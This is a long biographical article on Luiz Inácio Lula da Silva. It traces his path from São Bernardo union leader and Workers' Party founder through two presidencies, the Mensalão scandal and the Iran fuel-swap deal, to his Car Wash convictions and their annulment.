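# Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva: from metalworkers' union leader to president of Brazil

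## Union leader, party founder and three-time losing candidate, 1975–2002

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, known as Lula, is a former metalworker who has been president of Brazil since January 2023. This is his third term, after two from 2003 to 2010. On 25 October 2026, at the age of 80, he won a fourth, which begins on 5 January 2027. He has stood in every election for the Workers' Party (Partido dos Trabalhadores, PT), a left-wing party that he and other trade unionists founded in February 1980. His public career started in 1975 in a metalworkers' union on the edge of São Paulo, when Brazil was eleven years into a military dictatorship.

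### From Pernambuco to the union

Lula comes from the interior of Pernambuco, in Brazil's poor Northeast, where his parents farmed a small plot. His father left for the coast of São Paulo state shortly after Lula was born. In December 1952 his mother loaded the children onto an open truck and followed. The journey took 13 days, and when they arrived she found her husband living with another woman. Lula sold peanuts and tapioca on the street and learned to read only at ten. He still finished the primary years, getting further at school than his brothers and sisters, according to *PT* (Keck 2010), the online edition of a study of the party completed in 1991. At 14 he found work in a screw factory and began a course at SENAI, the national industrial training service, which made him a skilled lathe operator. This was a real step up for a boy of his background, who later recalled that car workers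 were the first people he knew of to buy televisions.

Lula had little interest in politics at first. In 1966 his brother José (Frei Chico), who was involved with the Communist Party, took him to a union meeting, where the attacks on his brother put him off unions. Two years later he agreed to stand for a minor union post, mostly out of a sense of adventure. According to Keck, the people who invited him thought they could control him. In 1975 the outgoing union president, Paulo Vidal, backed Lula as his successor for much the same reason. Vidal became secretary-general and expected to keep running the union. The regime arrested and tortured Frei Chico that year, and Lula later said this was when he lost his fear. By the end of 1976 he had stopped Vidal from speaking to the press ahead of him and was going to the factory gates to talk to members directly.

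### Unions under the dictatorship

The generals inherited a system for controlling labour from Getúlio Vargas, whose government had gathered Brazil's labour rules into a single code in 1943. Under the code, the state recognised one union for each trade and gave it a monopoly. Every worker in the trade, member or not, paid a day's wages a year towards the system, and the government set the rules for distributing the money. Labour courts settled disputes by compulsory arbitration. A strike was lawful only in rare cases, after a long bureaucratic procedure, and the code provided for no union representatives inside the factory. The Ministry of Labour could also replace elected union leaders with its own officials.

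Before the coup of 1964, governments that wanted labour's support had often left the harshest of these powers unused. The military used them fully. Keck reports 536 ministry interventions in union bodies between 1964 and 1970, 432 of them in the first two years. The government also fixed the annual wage rise, which left unions little to bargain over, and steered them towards running medical and dental services. The economy grew by about 11 per cent a year in the late 1960s and early 1970s (Macedo 2015, *Social Networks and Urban Space*), but workers gained little from it. In the 1970s the real minimum wage was 15 per cent below its 1963 level.

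Lula's first national campaign was for wages lost because the government had understated inflation. The government had put the rise in the cost of living in 1973 at 14.9 per cent, but in July 1977 a newspaper published a World Bank finding that it was 22.5 per cent. DIEESE, the unions' research institute, calculated that the metalworkers of São Bernardo needed a further 34.1 per cent to make up what they had lost. Lula called an assembly to demand the money and 900 people came; a week later there were 10,000. Neither the government nor the labour courts gave way. The following year the union boycotted the annual wage talks to show that taking part made no difference, and its members received the same rise as everyone else.

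### The strikes of 1978, 1979 and 1980

São Bernardo do Campo belongs to the ABC region, the industrial belt around São Paulo, whose factories built 70 per cent of Brazil's vehicles by 1970, so a stoppage there was hard to ignore. The first came on 12 May 1978 at the truck maker Scania, where the morning shift sat down in front of their machines and asked for more pay. Officially the union had not called the strike, so it could step in as negotiator. Only one worker, Gilson Menezes, spoke to managers, to protect the others' jobs. Lula refused a company request to send the men back. When Scania offered 6.5 per cent, he had Menezes pin the offer to the notice board, and the workers turned it down. Ford and other plants stopped too. The union eventually negotiated 11 per cent, and the wave of strikes that followed drew in about 500,000 workers in various industries. The state was fairly restrained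 at this stage. French (2022), in *Lula e a política da astúcia*, the Portuguese edition of his biography of Lula, recalls that the regional army commander even vouched publicly for the strikers' good intentions.

Both sides were prepared for the 1979 strike. The union, with some 25,000 members, held mass assemblies in the Vila Euclides football stadium, and the large factories stopped completely. In March the government took over the union. Its directors decided that Lula should step back and let a colleague, Djalma Bom, lead, but the crowd ignored Bom, demanded Lula and clashed with the police. Order returned only with the news that Lula was coming back. The strikers then agreed to a 45-day truce. When it ended, the employers would go no higher than 6 per cent. Lula had to present the workers in the stadium with a settlement he did not support, and he asked for and won a vote of confidence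 in the leadership. He called it the hardest day of his life. Some small far-left groups called him a *pelego*, the Brazilian term for a union official in the government's pocket. Across the country more than three million workers in fifteen states struck that year, and the government conceded wage adjustments every six months instead of every year.

The strike of 1980 was the longest and most bitter. Inflation had reached 110 per cent. On 1 April, when the PT was seven weeks old, hundreds of thousands of metalworkers stopped work with 27 demands, chiefly for higher wages and job security. Macedo describes how quickly the state responded: the regional labour court declared the strike illegal on 14 April, the ministry took over the union on 17 April, arrests of its leaders began on 19 April, and the authorities banned assemblies in public spaces a day later. Lula spent a month in jail. Because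 police now surrounded the factory gates, the strikers moved their pickets to bus stops, bars and the front doors of men who had gone back to work. They relied on relatives, neighbours and people from the same home town to keep one another on strike. The Catholic Church publicly supported them. But the employers refused to reopen talks, the strikers' savings ran down, and the strike ended on 11 May, after 41 days, without winning its demands. In *Brazil*, an article written at the time, Keck called it a defeat for the workers with political implications far beyond industrial relations.

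Pay was the main issue throughout these disputes, but it does not account for their intensity. A researcher quoted in the science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes the factory itself as a dictatorship and says workers demanded the right to go to the toilet without asking the foreman. French makes a similar point through the word *peão*, roughly "menial", which managers used for hourly workers and skilled men used for the unskilled. Lula said "we *peões*" to mean skilled and unskilled workers alike. In French's view, this helped unite a workforce that had been deeply divided.

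### Radical or negotiator?

Scholars emphasise different things about Lula in these years. French describes him as a negotiator. In the stadium Lula told strikers that their quarrel was with the companies, not with the government or the police. He asked for discipline, and occasionally had left-wing students removed for handing out leaflets. His speeches appealed to fairness and decency and did not call for a different kind of society. Keck puts more weight on the break with the past. In her account, the São Bernardo leaders distrusted both the state and the elite politicians who opposed it, and wanted workers to speak for themselves. Macedo goes further and says the 1980 strike took on the character of an open rebellion against the regime, although he also reports that historians now see more continuity with pre-1964 unions than they once did.

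The evidence from Lula's words and bargaining strongly supports French's reading. However, an ordinary wage strike usually broke the law under the 1943 code, so a union leader who only wanted to negotiate had to defy the government. This probably explains how a general could denounce Lula's advisers as communists while parts of the far left dismissed him as a sell-out.

### A party of their own

The same legal position explains why union leaders wanted a party. Keck argues that as long as the ministry and the police intervened on the employers' side, any large strike became a political conflict, and some leaders concluded that they could not win it by striking alone. Metalworkers from across São Paulo state voted for the idea at a congress in January 1979. The regime was then about to allow new parties, partly in the hope of splitting its opponents. Since 1965 it had permitted only a government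 party and a tolerated opposition, the MDB.

Others were in more of a hurry than Lula to found a party. In mid-1979 he joined talks about a broader popular party with MDB politicians and intellectuals. They included the sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who later defeated him in two presidential elections. A participant remembered Cardoso and an ally going through the draft programme item by item, counting how many politicians each point would attract or drive away. Cardoso stayed in the MDB. On 10 February 1980 about a thousand people met at the Colégio Sion, a school in São Paulo, to approve the new party's manifesto, and at least 500 signed it as founders. Union leaders such as Olívio Dutra of the Porto Alegre bank workers and Jacó Bittar of the oil workers formed the party's core. It also attracted intellectuals, students, activists from Catholic community groups, several Trotskyist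 organisations and a handful of sitting legislators, who brought offices, telephones and cars with drivers.

Most Communists stayed out of the PT because they held that Brazil already had a workers' party, their own, and feared that the PT's radicalism would endanger the negotiated return to civilian rule. In the left's other tradition, which went back to Vargas, unions had supported friendly governments in exchange for looser controls. The PT's founders did not want a party line imposed from above or a patron in government. They planned a party in which local groups of members would debate and shape the programme. Lula insisted that it be open to all wage earners and that unions not join it as institutions. Sader noted in *The Workers Party in Brazil* that the result was unusual, because very few new working-class parties had appeared anywhere since the 1930s.

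Scholars also disagree about how much of this depended on Lula. Keck treats him as indispensable, but lists him along with other conditions such as a large industrial workforce, an organised left that had prepared the ground, and politicians willing to switch. French, in the Wilson Center's *Thinking Brazil* (2006), argued that the party could not have won the presidency without Lula's leadership, and that Brazilians had tended to play down his role.

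### From the margins to the presidency

Electoral law required the new party to organise in a fifth of the municipalities of at least nine states and barred it from taking union money. The party claimed some 212,000 members by September 1981 and gained provisional registration the following February. In November 1982 Lula ran for governor of São Paulo, the state where the party was strongest, and received 10.77 per cent of the vote.

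Lula did better outside elections at first. In 1983 he helped to found the Central Única dos Trabalhadores (CUT), a national federation of unions from different trades, which was the kind of body the labour code prohibited. In 1984 he was one of the leaders of Diretas Já ("direct elections now"), a campaign of mass rallies for the right to elect the president. Congress rejected the necessary constitutional amendment. An electoral college instead chose a civilian, Tancredo Neves, whom the PT refused to endorse. In 1986 Lula won a seat in Congress with about 650,000 votes, more than any other candidate in the country, and so helped to write the democratic constitution of 1988.

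In 1989, Brazil held its first direct presidential election in almost three decades. Lula ran on immediate land reform and a default on the foreign debt. He came second in the first round with 17.49 per cent and advanced to a runoff, which Brazil holds when no candidate wins more than half of the valid votes. He lost the runoff to Fernando Collor de Mello, a business-friendly candidate who campaigned against corruption, but won 46.97 per cent, coming much closer than most people had thought possible for a PT candidate.

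Lula lost the next two elections more clearly. As finance minister, Cardoso had overseen the introduction of a new currency, the real, which ended years of extreme inflation. In 1994 he won in a single round, while Lula received 27.04 per cent. Lula's running mate in 1998 was Leonel Brizola, the best-known heir of the Vargas tradition that the PT had set out to replace. Lula received 31.71 per cent, and Cardoso again won without a runoff. Lula's first-round share had risen each time, but with an alliance confined to the left he remained far short of half the vote.

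For the 2002 election, Lula dropped his demand that Brazil audit its foreign debt before paying it. Banks and investors had feared that even a partial default would spread through the world economy. In June, with the currency falling as his lead in the polls held, he published the Letter to the Brazilian People, in which he promised to respect the country's contracts and to run a budget surplus before interest payments for as long as it took to keep the public debt under control. He also used the letter to attack Cardoso's economic model and promise growth and social reform, so he was not adopting his opponent's programme. He chose as his running mate José Alencar, a textile magnate from the small, right-of-centre Liberal Party, making this the first Lula ticket to extend beyond the left.

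This change is less surprising if one accepts French's picture of the union years, since Lula had already asked a stadium full of strikers in 1979 to accept less than they wanted. It was still a substantial change from his 1989 campaign, and voters he had previously failed to win responded to it. He won 46.44 per cent in the first round. In the runoff on 27 October 2002, his 57th birthday, he beat José Serra, the candidate of Cardoso's party, with 61.27 per cent, or almost 53 million votes.

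## Two terms as president, 2003–2010

Lula took office on 1 January 2003 with a large popular vote, but the PT held less than a fifth of the seats in the lower house of Congress, and he governed through a coalition of twelve parties. Inflation had reached 12.53 per cent in 2002, and many investors still doubted that he would keep the promises in his Letter to the Brazilian People. His first economic decisions were largely meant to reassure them.

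### Budget surpluses and the commodity boom

Lula put the central bank under Henrique Meirelles, a former president of BankBoston who had just won a seat in Congress for Cardoso's party, the PSDB. The finance minister, Antônio Palocci, a doctor by training, belonged to the PT but also kept to Cardoso's policy. The central bank held interest rates high to bring inflation down. The government kept Lula's promise of a budget surplus before interest payments, and Palocci raised the target from 3.75 to 4.25 per cent of GDP. The surplus went towards the interest bill, so the debt grew more slowly and lenders had less reason to fear a default. The surplus also left less money for the social spending the PT had campaigned on.

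In 1989 Lula had proposed defaulting on Brazil's foreign debt, but in December 2005 his government announced that it would repay its remaining debt to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), about $15.5 billion, two years early. IMF loans come with conditions on economic policy, and Lula's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, later said that relying on the Fund had also kept Brazil from saying certain things in the past, as Agência Brasil reported in *Minister criticizes new penalties to Iran imposed by Security Council of UN* (2010).

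The economy grew about 4.1 per cent a year on average over the two terms, the best rate in two decades, and inflation had fallen to 5.90 per cent by 2010. Output fell by only 0.2 per cent during the world financial crisis. Alan Mulally, the head of Ford, credited the government's incentive programmes with pulling Brazil out of the crisis, although Ford, as a carmaker, had reason to favour them.

Lula's policies probably explain only part of this record. World prices for Brazil's commodity exports rose steeply and international interest rates fell, and he controlled neither. Brazilians also bought more, partly because of a higher minimum wage and cash payments to poor families. The export boom helped Brazil repay the IMF by bringing in dollars. Productivity did not keep pace with growth, which is consistent with the view that favourable prices and extra demand drove much of the expansion.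 Policy probably mattered most at the beginning, when caution helped to calm the markets, and later in determining who shared in the gains.

### Bolsa Família

At his inauguration Lula said he wanted every Brazilian to eat three meals a day. His first programme for this, Fome Zero ("Zero Hunger"), aimed to end hunger within four years, but the government never carried it out in full. A scheme to find first jobs for young people did worse, placing fewer than 15,000 against a plan for 260,000 a year. Bolsa Família, the programme that lasted, gave poor families a monthly cash payment on condition that their children went to school and had health checks.

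Bolsa Família, Lula's cash benefit for poor families, drew mostly on existing programmes. Cristovam Buarque had pioneered a school grant, Bolsa Escola, as governor in Brasília, and Cardoso had made it national in 2001. The national programme reached 5.1 million families. Cardoso's government also ran separate payments for food and cooking gas, each with its own administration. In 2003 Lula merged these schemes and a food card into a single benefit under one ministry, which cut costs and spared families from dealing with several offices. The law establishing Bolsa Família dates from January 2004.

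Town halls register families and agree with the federal government to provide the services that the conditions require. The federal government then pays each family directly, preferably through the mother, who withdraws the money with a card from a state-owned bank. Anyone can look up the recipients and amounts online. This bypasses the state governors, as well as the local politicians who might otherwise have presented the money as a personal favour.

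At the rates in force shortly after Lula left office, a family qualified if its monthly income was below 140 reais per person. It received 32 reais a month for each child under 16, up to five children, and 38 reais for each 16- or 17-year-old, up to two. Families with less than 70 reais per person received a further 70 reais, so one with three younger children and a 16-year-old would have received 204 reais a month. The authorities checked school attendance every two months and permanently cancelled the benefit after five consecutive failures. In 2006 the programme covered about 11.2 million families, or 44 million people, and cost roughly 0.5 per cent of GDP, or 2.5 per cent of government spending.

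Critics said that the payments would discourage work and buy the votes of the poor. The World Bank, which was not a neutral observer because it had lent Brazil money to help manage the programme, found no reduction in adult work. Researchers studying poor children enrolled in 2005 found that 64 per cent no longer received the benefit by 2019, which is evidence against permanent dependence. The charge of vote-buying is harder to settle. The programme probably did help Lula in 2006, but voters commonly reward governments that make them better off, and the direct payments gave local bosses less to bargain with.

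The programme reduced inequality, but by less than its fame suggests. The International Policy Centre for Inclusive Growth, a United Nations research body, found that more than 80 per cent of the money went to families in poverty and attributed about 20 per cent of the fall in inequality since 2001 to the programme. The most likely causes of the rest are the job market and the minimum wage, which both improved in these years. The World Bank credited four successive presidents with reducing the poverty rate from 41 per cent in 1990 to 25.6 per cent in 2006.

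### The Mensalão and the 2006 election

Lula had given most government posts to his own party, the PT, which left him little to offer his coalition partners. On 6 June 2005 Roberto Jefferson, a deputy from one of the allied parties, told the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo that the PT's treasurer, Delúbio Soares, was paying deputies from these parties 30,000 reais a month, then about $12,000, to vote with the government. Recipients called the payment the *mensalão*, roughly "big monthly allowance". Jefferson had his own motives for speaking out, because the press had just linked him to bribery at the postal service, where a hidden camera had filmed an official pocketing cash, and he felt that his allies had abandoned him.

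The alleged scheme ran through Marcos Valério, whose advertising agencies held large government contracts. Money from state advertising budgets and bank loans passed through the agencies' accounts, and politicians or their aides collected it in cash. Congressional investigators found records of the withdrawals, some made close to important votes. For example, someone withdrew 200,000 reais on 6 August 2003, the day after the lower house first approved a reform of social security. The timing is suggestive, but it does not prove what any one payment was for, and many payments were not monthly. Some deputies said the money had settled campaign debts, which the investigators called a "lame excuse".

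Lula's chief of staff, José Dirceu, resigned. In August the manager of Lula's 2002 campaign testified that he had received payment through offshore accounts. Lula then said in a televised speech that he felt betrayed, that he had not known about these practices, and that the PT and the government owed the country an apology.

In August 2007 the Supreme Federal Court (STF), which tries members of Congress, accepted charges against 40 people, but Lula was not among them. When the trial opened five years later, Jefferson's lawyer asked the court to add him. The justices refused because only the prosecutor-general could decide whom to charge, as Congresso em Foco reported in *STF rejeita novamente inclusão de Lula no mensalão*. Their decision left open what Lula knew. A month later the magazine Veja reported that Valério had told friends Lula was behind the whole scheme. Dirceu's allies dismissed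 this as a lie from a desperate man facing prison, and no conclusive evidence has emerged that Lula ordered the payments or knew of them.

The case against those around him was much stronger. The prosecution presented Dirceu as the leader and traced his dealings with other parties back to the 2002 campaign, according to Congresso em Foco's *Todos os envolvidos no caso do mensalão*. In 2012 the court convicted Dirceu, Soares and José Genoino, a former PT president, of bribery. It later reversed itself on a separate charge of forming a criminal gang and cleared all three, along with Valério, according to Congresso em Foco's *Maioria do STF absolve condenados no mensalão de formação de quadrilha*. When the proceedings ended in March 2014, there were 24 convictions and 13 acquittals, and 20 people were in prison. Congresso em Foco's *Mensalão termina com 20 presos e 13 absolvições* also records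 that most of the justices accepted the central accusation that politicians had used public money to buy support in Congress for Lula's first government.

The scandal ended the careers of several PT leaders, but Lula remained president. In October 2006 he won a runoff against Geraldo Alckmin of the PSDB with 60.83 per cent of the vote, almost the same share as in 2002. He left office on 1 January 2011 with more than 80 per cent of Brazilians rating his government positively, and his former chief of staff, Dilma Rousseff, succeeded him.

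### Trade, the Security Council and BRIC

Abroad, Lula argued that a few powerful states made rules that were unfair to everyone else. In September 2003 he told the United Nations General Assembly that a country practising democracy at home should want international decisions to be equally open and representative (*Statement by H. E. Luiz Inacio Lula da Silva*, 2003). In the same speech he attacked the protectionism of rich countries and called for new permanent members of the Security Council.

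World Trade Organization (WTO) talks in Cancún, Mexico, had collapsed nine days earlier. Brazil, India and China had led a group of more than 20 developing countries at the talks. The group was generally known as the G20, but it was separate from the later summits of large economies. It wanted rich countries to stop subsidising their farm exports, because subsidised crops undercut farmers elsewhere. According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, this put the group at odds with the United States and the European Union.

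Brazil also objected to how the talks worked. In *Brazil redraws the trade map*, Amorim described how the United States and the European Union had settled farm trade between themselves in 1992 and then presented the result to other countries as already decided. At Cancún, he argued, developing countries made clear that they would no longer accept this. He saw the breakdown as a necessary step towards a framework agreement in Geneva in July 2004, which included a proposal to eliminate farm export subsidies. However, PBS (2003) reported that the talks broke down when poorer countries resisted a European push for new rules on investment and competition, rather than over farming. The group had shown that it could stay united, but the wider round of trade talks was still unfinished when Lula left office.

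Brazil had a direct interest in this as an efficient farm exporter. Lula told the General Assembly that he fully supported free trade, provided that everyone could compete on equal terms. Brazil also had commercial reasons to seek partners in the developing world. Amorim pointed out that developing countries were buying almost half of Brazil's exports by 2004.

Brazil made the same argument in its bid for a permanent seat on the Security Council, the UN's most powerful body. Five countries (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have permanent seats and can veto the Council's decisions. In July 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan submitted a plan to enlarge the Council from 15 to 25 members. The UN General Assembly's draft resolution *Security Council reform* (2005) provided for six new permanent seats: two each for Africa and Asia, one for Latin America and the Caribbean,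 and one for the group that includes Western Europe. The new permanent members would not use a veto until the UN had reviewed the question fifteen years after the change took effect.

The four sponsors wanted permanent seats for themselves, and RFE/RL (2005) reported that China opposed one for Japan. The United States supported Japan's candidacy but warned that a vote would be divisive, according to the United Nations' *Twenty-eight more speakers state their positions in General Assembly debate*. The plan needed the support of two-thirds of the UN's 191 members, which was out of reach without the African Union's 53, and the African Union refused to back it. The sponsors gave up on a vote at the end of August, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *G4 drops plan for UN vote* (2005). The following month, Amorim told the General Assembly that the Council suffered from a "democracy deficit",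 according to UN News' *Security Council needs to include more members from developing world, says Brazil* (2005). The complaint was reasonable, but the plan would still have reserved permanent seats for a few countries, with Brazil as one of eleven permanent members in a body of 25.

Brazil had more success with a smaller group. On 16 June 2009 the leaders of Brazil, Russia, India and China held their first BRIC summit in the Russian city of Yekaterinburg. The BRIC (2009) joint statement called for developing economies to have a greater say in the Western-run international financial institutions, whose heads should be chosen openly and on merit. The four governments found it harder to agree on the Security Council, where Russia and China already had permanent seats and vetoes. In the statement, those two countries supported the aspirations of Brazil and India "to play a greater role in the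 United Nations", but did not mention permanent seats for them.

### The Iran deal

The most ambitious attempt to act on these ideas came in May 2010, when Lula and the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went to Tehran to negotiate over Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments suspected that Iran wanted the ability to build a weapon. Iran said its programme was peaceful. It needed fuel for a reactor in Tehran that made medical isotopes, and in October 2009 the United States, Russia, France and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had offered to supply the fuel if Iran first sent most of its low-enriched uranium abroad. Iran agreed in principle but then tried to change the terms, and the deal fell through.

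Brazil and Turkey revived an earlier offer to exchange Iranian low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel. Under the *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* of 17 May (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2010), Iran would deposit 1,200 kilograms of the uranium in Turkey within a month of a final agreement and receive 120 kilograms of fuel within a year. The uranium would remain Iranian property, under observation by Iran and the IAEA, and Turkey would return it on request if the other side broke the agreement. The exchange could not start until the four parties to the original offer accepted it.

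The fuel swap that Brazil and Turkey brokered with Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of enriched uranium abroad, the same amount as proposed in October. Since then, Iran's stockpile had grown from about 1,600 kilograms to as much as 2,400, according to French estimates quoted by Crail in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran*. The swap would originally have removed three-quarters of the stockpile, but now might remove only half. Iran had also begun enriching uranium to 20 per cent, a step closer to weapons grade, and announced that it would continue even if the exchange went ahead. The US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, thought that Iran had signed only to escape new sanctions. She said that "buying time for Iran" made the world more dangerous, in remarks quoted by the Elcano Royal Institute (2010).

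Brazil replied that it had obtained what Washington had asked for. On 20 April President Barack Obama had written to Lula that the export of 1,200 kilograms of uranium would build confidence, and had urged Brazil to press Iran to hold it in Turkey. Amorim said nobody had told Brazil the deal was worthless unless Iran stopped enriching to 20 per cent. American officials disputed this, saying they had raised the issue with Brazil and that the letter was never meant as a full statement of the US position. Crail quotes a Brazilian diplomat as saying the exchange was only ever a first step towards wider talks.

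It is hard to call Lula naive about the terms, because the declaration met the specific requests in Obama's letter. But Iran's stockpile had grown since October and it was still enriching uranium, which made those terms worth less, and a deal that depended on American consent needed to address both problems.

On 9 June the Security Council voted 12 to 2 for new sanctions, with Brazil and Turkey, both temporary members, voting against and Lebanon abstaining. In the record of the UN Security Council's *6335th meeting* (2010), Brazil's ambassador, Maria Luiza Viotti, argued that sanctions would hurt ordinary Iranians and strengthen opponents of dialogue. She also complained that the permanent members and one outside country had negotiated for months behind closed doors, and that the formal replies to Iran had arrived only hours before the vote. Amorim had made much the same objection about trade.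 In remarks carried by Democracy Now!'s *Turkey and Brazil Vote Against Iranian Sanctions*, Lula called the decision a mistake and said that this time it was Iran that had wanted to negotiate.

The vote also showed that Brazil did not speak for all of the developing world. Russia and China, Brazil's partners in BRIC, supported the sanctions, as did Nigeria, Uganda and Gabon. Amorim suggested that weaker countries might have given in to pressure from the permanent members, Agência Brasil reported. That may be true of some of them, but it does not explain the votes of Russia and China, which were permanent members themselves.

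Critics also accused Lula of indulging authoritarian governments. Burton (2010), in *Brazil's rejection of sanctions against Iran*, described his approach as conciliatory throughout his presidency and noted his good relations with Cuba and with Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez. The criticism was sharpest in March 2010, after a Cuban dissident had died on hunger strike in prison. Lula told an interviewer that other countries should respect Cuba's legal system, as he wanted them to respect Brazil's, and he compared hunger strikers to criminals demanding their release. More broadly, he argued that dialogue achieved more than isolation. This is a serious argument for negotiating with Iran, where there was something to negotiate about, but a much weaker defence of his remarks on Cuba, especially since a dictatorship had once jailed him for leading a strike.

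## Conviction, annulment and return to the presidency, 2014–2023

Lula went to prison for a second time in April 2018, almost 38 years after the strike that led to his first arrest. A court had convicted him of corruption in a case that grew out of Operation Car Wash (Lava Jato), an investigation that police and prosecutors in the southern city of Curitiba began in March 2014. They found that construction companies had shared out contracts with the state oil company, Petrobras, overcharged for the work and passed part of the money to Petrobras executives and politicians. Suspects who confessed and named others received lighter sentences, so investigators could work their way up to company bosses and party leaders. Sergio Moro, the federal judge who oversaw the Curitiba cases, became a hero to many Brazilians. Meanwhile, crowds were demanding the removal of Lula's successor, Dilma Rousseff,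 and Congress dismissed her in August 2016 for breaking budget rules.

### The beachfront apartment

In September 2016 prosecutors charged Lula with taking bribes from OAS, one of the construction companies. They alleged that OAS had paid 87 million reais in bribes for contracts at two Petrobras refineries, and that about 3.7 million of this had gone to Lula personally. They said he received most of his share as a three-level penthouse that OAS had renovated for him in the seaside town of Guarujá, and the rest as payment for storing his belongings after he left office.

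Lula and his wife, Marisa Letícia, had paid instalments on a flat in the building to a housing cooperative, which later ran into financial trouble and handed the development over to OAS. The defence said they had been buying a smaller flat on a lower floor and had never owned the triplex, which was still in the company's name. Léo Pinheiro, the former president of OAS, testified that the triplex was Lula's and that OAS had deducted its cost from bribes it owed the PT. But Pinheiro was a defendant in the same case and wanted a plea bargain, so he had a strong motive to help the prosecution.

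Prosecutors also used a 2010 article in the newspaper O Globo about delays to the couple's triplex. The article is more credible because it appeared four years before Operation Car Wash began. However, it offered no documents to prove ownership and mentioned neither OAS nor Petrobras, as the news site The Intercept noted in *Leaked Chats Between Brazilian Judge and Prosecutor Who Imprisoned Lula* (2019).

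On 12 July 2017 Moro sentenced Lula to nine and a half years for money laundering and passive corruption (accepting a bribe as an official). He acquitted Lula over the storage costs. In January 2018 three appeal judges unanimously upheld the conviction and increased the sentence to 12 years and one month. In April 2019 a higher court also upheld the conviction but reduced the sentence to eight years and ten months.

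Lula's second conviction concerned a country house in Atibaia, in the interior of São Paulo state, which he and his family often used. Prosecutors said that OAS and another builder, Odebrecht, had helped pay for 1.02 million reais of renovations as a favour to him. Moro accepted the charges, but his successor, Gabriela Hardt, sentenced Lula on 6 February 2019 to 12 years and 11 months in prison. The appeal court raised this to just over 17 years.

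### Prison and the 2018 election

Since 2016 the STF had allowed courts to jail defendants who had lost their first appeal, even if they could still appeal to higher courts. Lula petitioned the STF for habeas corpus to stay free until his appeals ended. The justices refused by 6 votes to 5 in the early hours of 5 April 2018. The majority followed Justice Edson Fachin's opinion, according to a court notice republished by Santa Catarina's state electoral court (TRE-SC, 2018). Justice Rosa Weber disagreed with the rule but voted against Lula because she felt bound to apply it until the court reconsidered it. Moro ordered Lula's arrest the same day. Lula went to the headquarters of his old union in São Bernardo, stayed there among supporters for two days and surrendered on 7 April. He served his time in a Federal Police building in Curitiba.

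Lula was leading the polls for that October's presidential election. In July an appeal judge on weekend duty, Rogério Favreto, ordered his release so he could take part in the campaign. Moro was on holiday and had no authority over the matter, but he called the Federal Police to argue against obeying the order. Other appeal judges then overruled Favreto.

The PT registered Lula as its candidate anyway. The Clean Record Law (Ficha Limpa), which he had signed himself in 2010, bars people from office once an appeal court has upheld certain convictions. In August the UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts, asked Brazil to let him exercise his political rights while it considered his complaint. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs national elections, barred him by 6 votes to 1. Fachin, who had voted to let Lula go to prison, dissented because he believed that Brazil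 had to respect the committee's request.

Fernando Haddad, a former mayor of São Paulo, replaced Lula as the candidate and lost the runoff to Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right congressman and former army captain, who won 55.13 per cent of the vote. Lula might have lost too, but he had been the leading candidate before his conviction removed him from the race. Bolsonaro then made Moro, the judge who had convicted Lula, his minister of justice.

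In November 2019 the STF reversed its rule, again by 6 votes to 5, and decided that defendants should not start serving their sentences until they had exhausted their appeals. Lula left prison the next day, after 580 days. He still had two convictions, so the Clean Record Law continued to bar him from office.

### The leaked messages

By then the case against Lula looked different because of private messages from the Car Wash prosecutors, which The Intercept had started publishing in June 2019. They included conversations between Moro and the prosecutors' leader, Deltan Dallagnol. Moro had suggested reversing the order of two planned stages of the investigation. After a month without an operation, he asked whether it had not been a long time since the last one. In December 2015 he passed on a tip about a possible witness to property dealings by one of Lula's children.

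Some of the messages concerned the evidence. Four days before filing the charges, Dallagnol told colleagues he was "apprehensive" about the apartment story and the link with Petrobras, without which the case would not have belonged in Curitiba. After the charges became public, he explained to Moro that the prosecutors had presented Lula as the head of the whole scheme in order to connect him with the 87 million reais in bribes. Moro replied that the criticism was out of proportion and told him to stand firm.

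Moro responded to the reports by saying the messages contained "no sign of any abnormality". He complained that The Intercept had taken them out of context, had not contacted him before publication and had ignored the huge corruption scheme Car Wash had exposed. He also condemned the hacking of the prosecutors' phones. The prosecutors said their work had been lawful and impartial, but did not deny that the messages were genuine.

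Legal experts disagreed about how serious this was. In Borges and Timm's *Do the Lava Jato Leaks Show Illegal or Unethical Behavior* (2019), a debate between two Brazilian law professors, Ademar Borges argued that the conviction could not stand because Moro had not been impartial. *The Incredible Shrinking Scandal* (2019), a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, defended the prosecutors. The blogger, who disclosed a friendly acquaintance with Dallagnol, had at first called the private contact "the height of impropriety", but now pointed out that a judge who supervises an investigation has to deal with prosecutors in private, for example over search warrants. He also thought that Dallagnol's doubts were only those of a lawyer preparing for a difficult case.

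This is a reasonable reading of Dallagnol's doubts, since a careful prosecutor looks for weak points. It is a less convincing reading of Moro's conduct. A judge's job in Brazil includes approving search warrants, but not finding witnesses for the prosecution or encouraging prosecutors after public criticism.

The Intercept also reported, in *Brazil's Top Prosecutors Who Indicted Lula Schemed in Secret Messages* (2019), that prosecutors had discussed how to block or weaken an interview with Lula before the 2018 election because they feared it would help the PT. The Global Anticorruption Blog replied that the prosecutors' hostility to the PT in September 2018 did not prove that they were politically biased when they charged Lula in 2016. By 2018 the PT had been attacking the prosecutors for years, and Car Wash had also pursued the PT's opponents.

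### The wrong court

On 8 March 2021 Fachin ruled that the Curitiba court had lacked jurisdiction over Lula's cases. He annulled both convictions and the court's decisions in two unfinished cases about Lula's foundation, the Lula Institute. The ruling left Lula free to run for office again, as Richter (2021) reported in *Lula's convictions in Car Wash cases overturned*.

Fachin based his decision on a line of earlier rulings. In 2015 the STF held that Curitiba could not become the court for every case of money diverted to political parties, and that a plea bargain signed there did not entitle it to try everyone the witness named. Over the following years the justices moved more cases out of Curitiba. In September 2020 one of the court's two five-member panels removed a case about Transpetro, even though Petrobras owned the whole company. Lula's lawyers filed their petition two months later.

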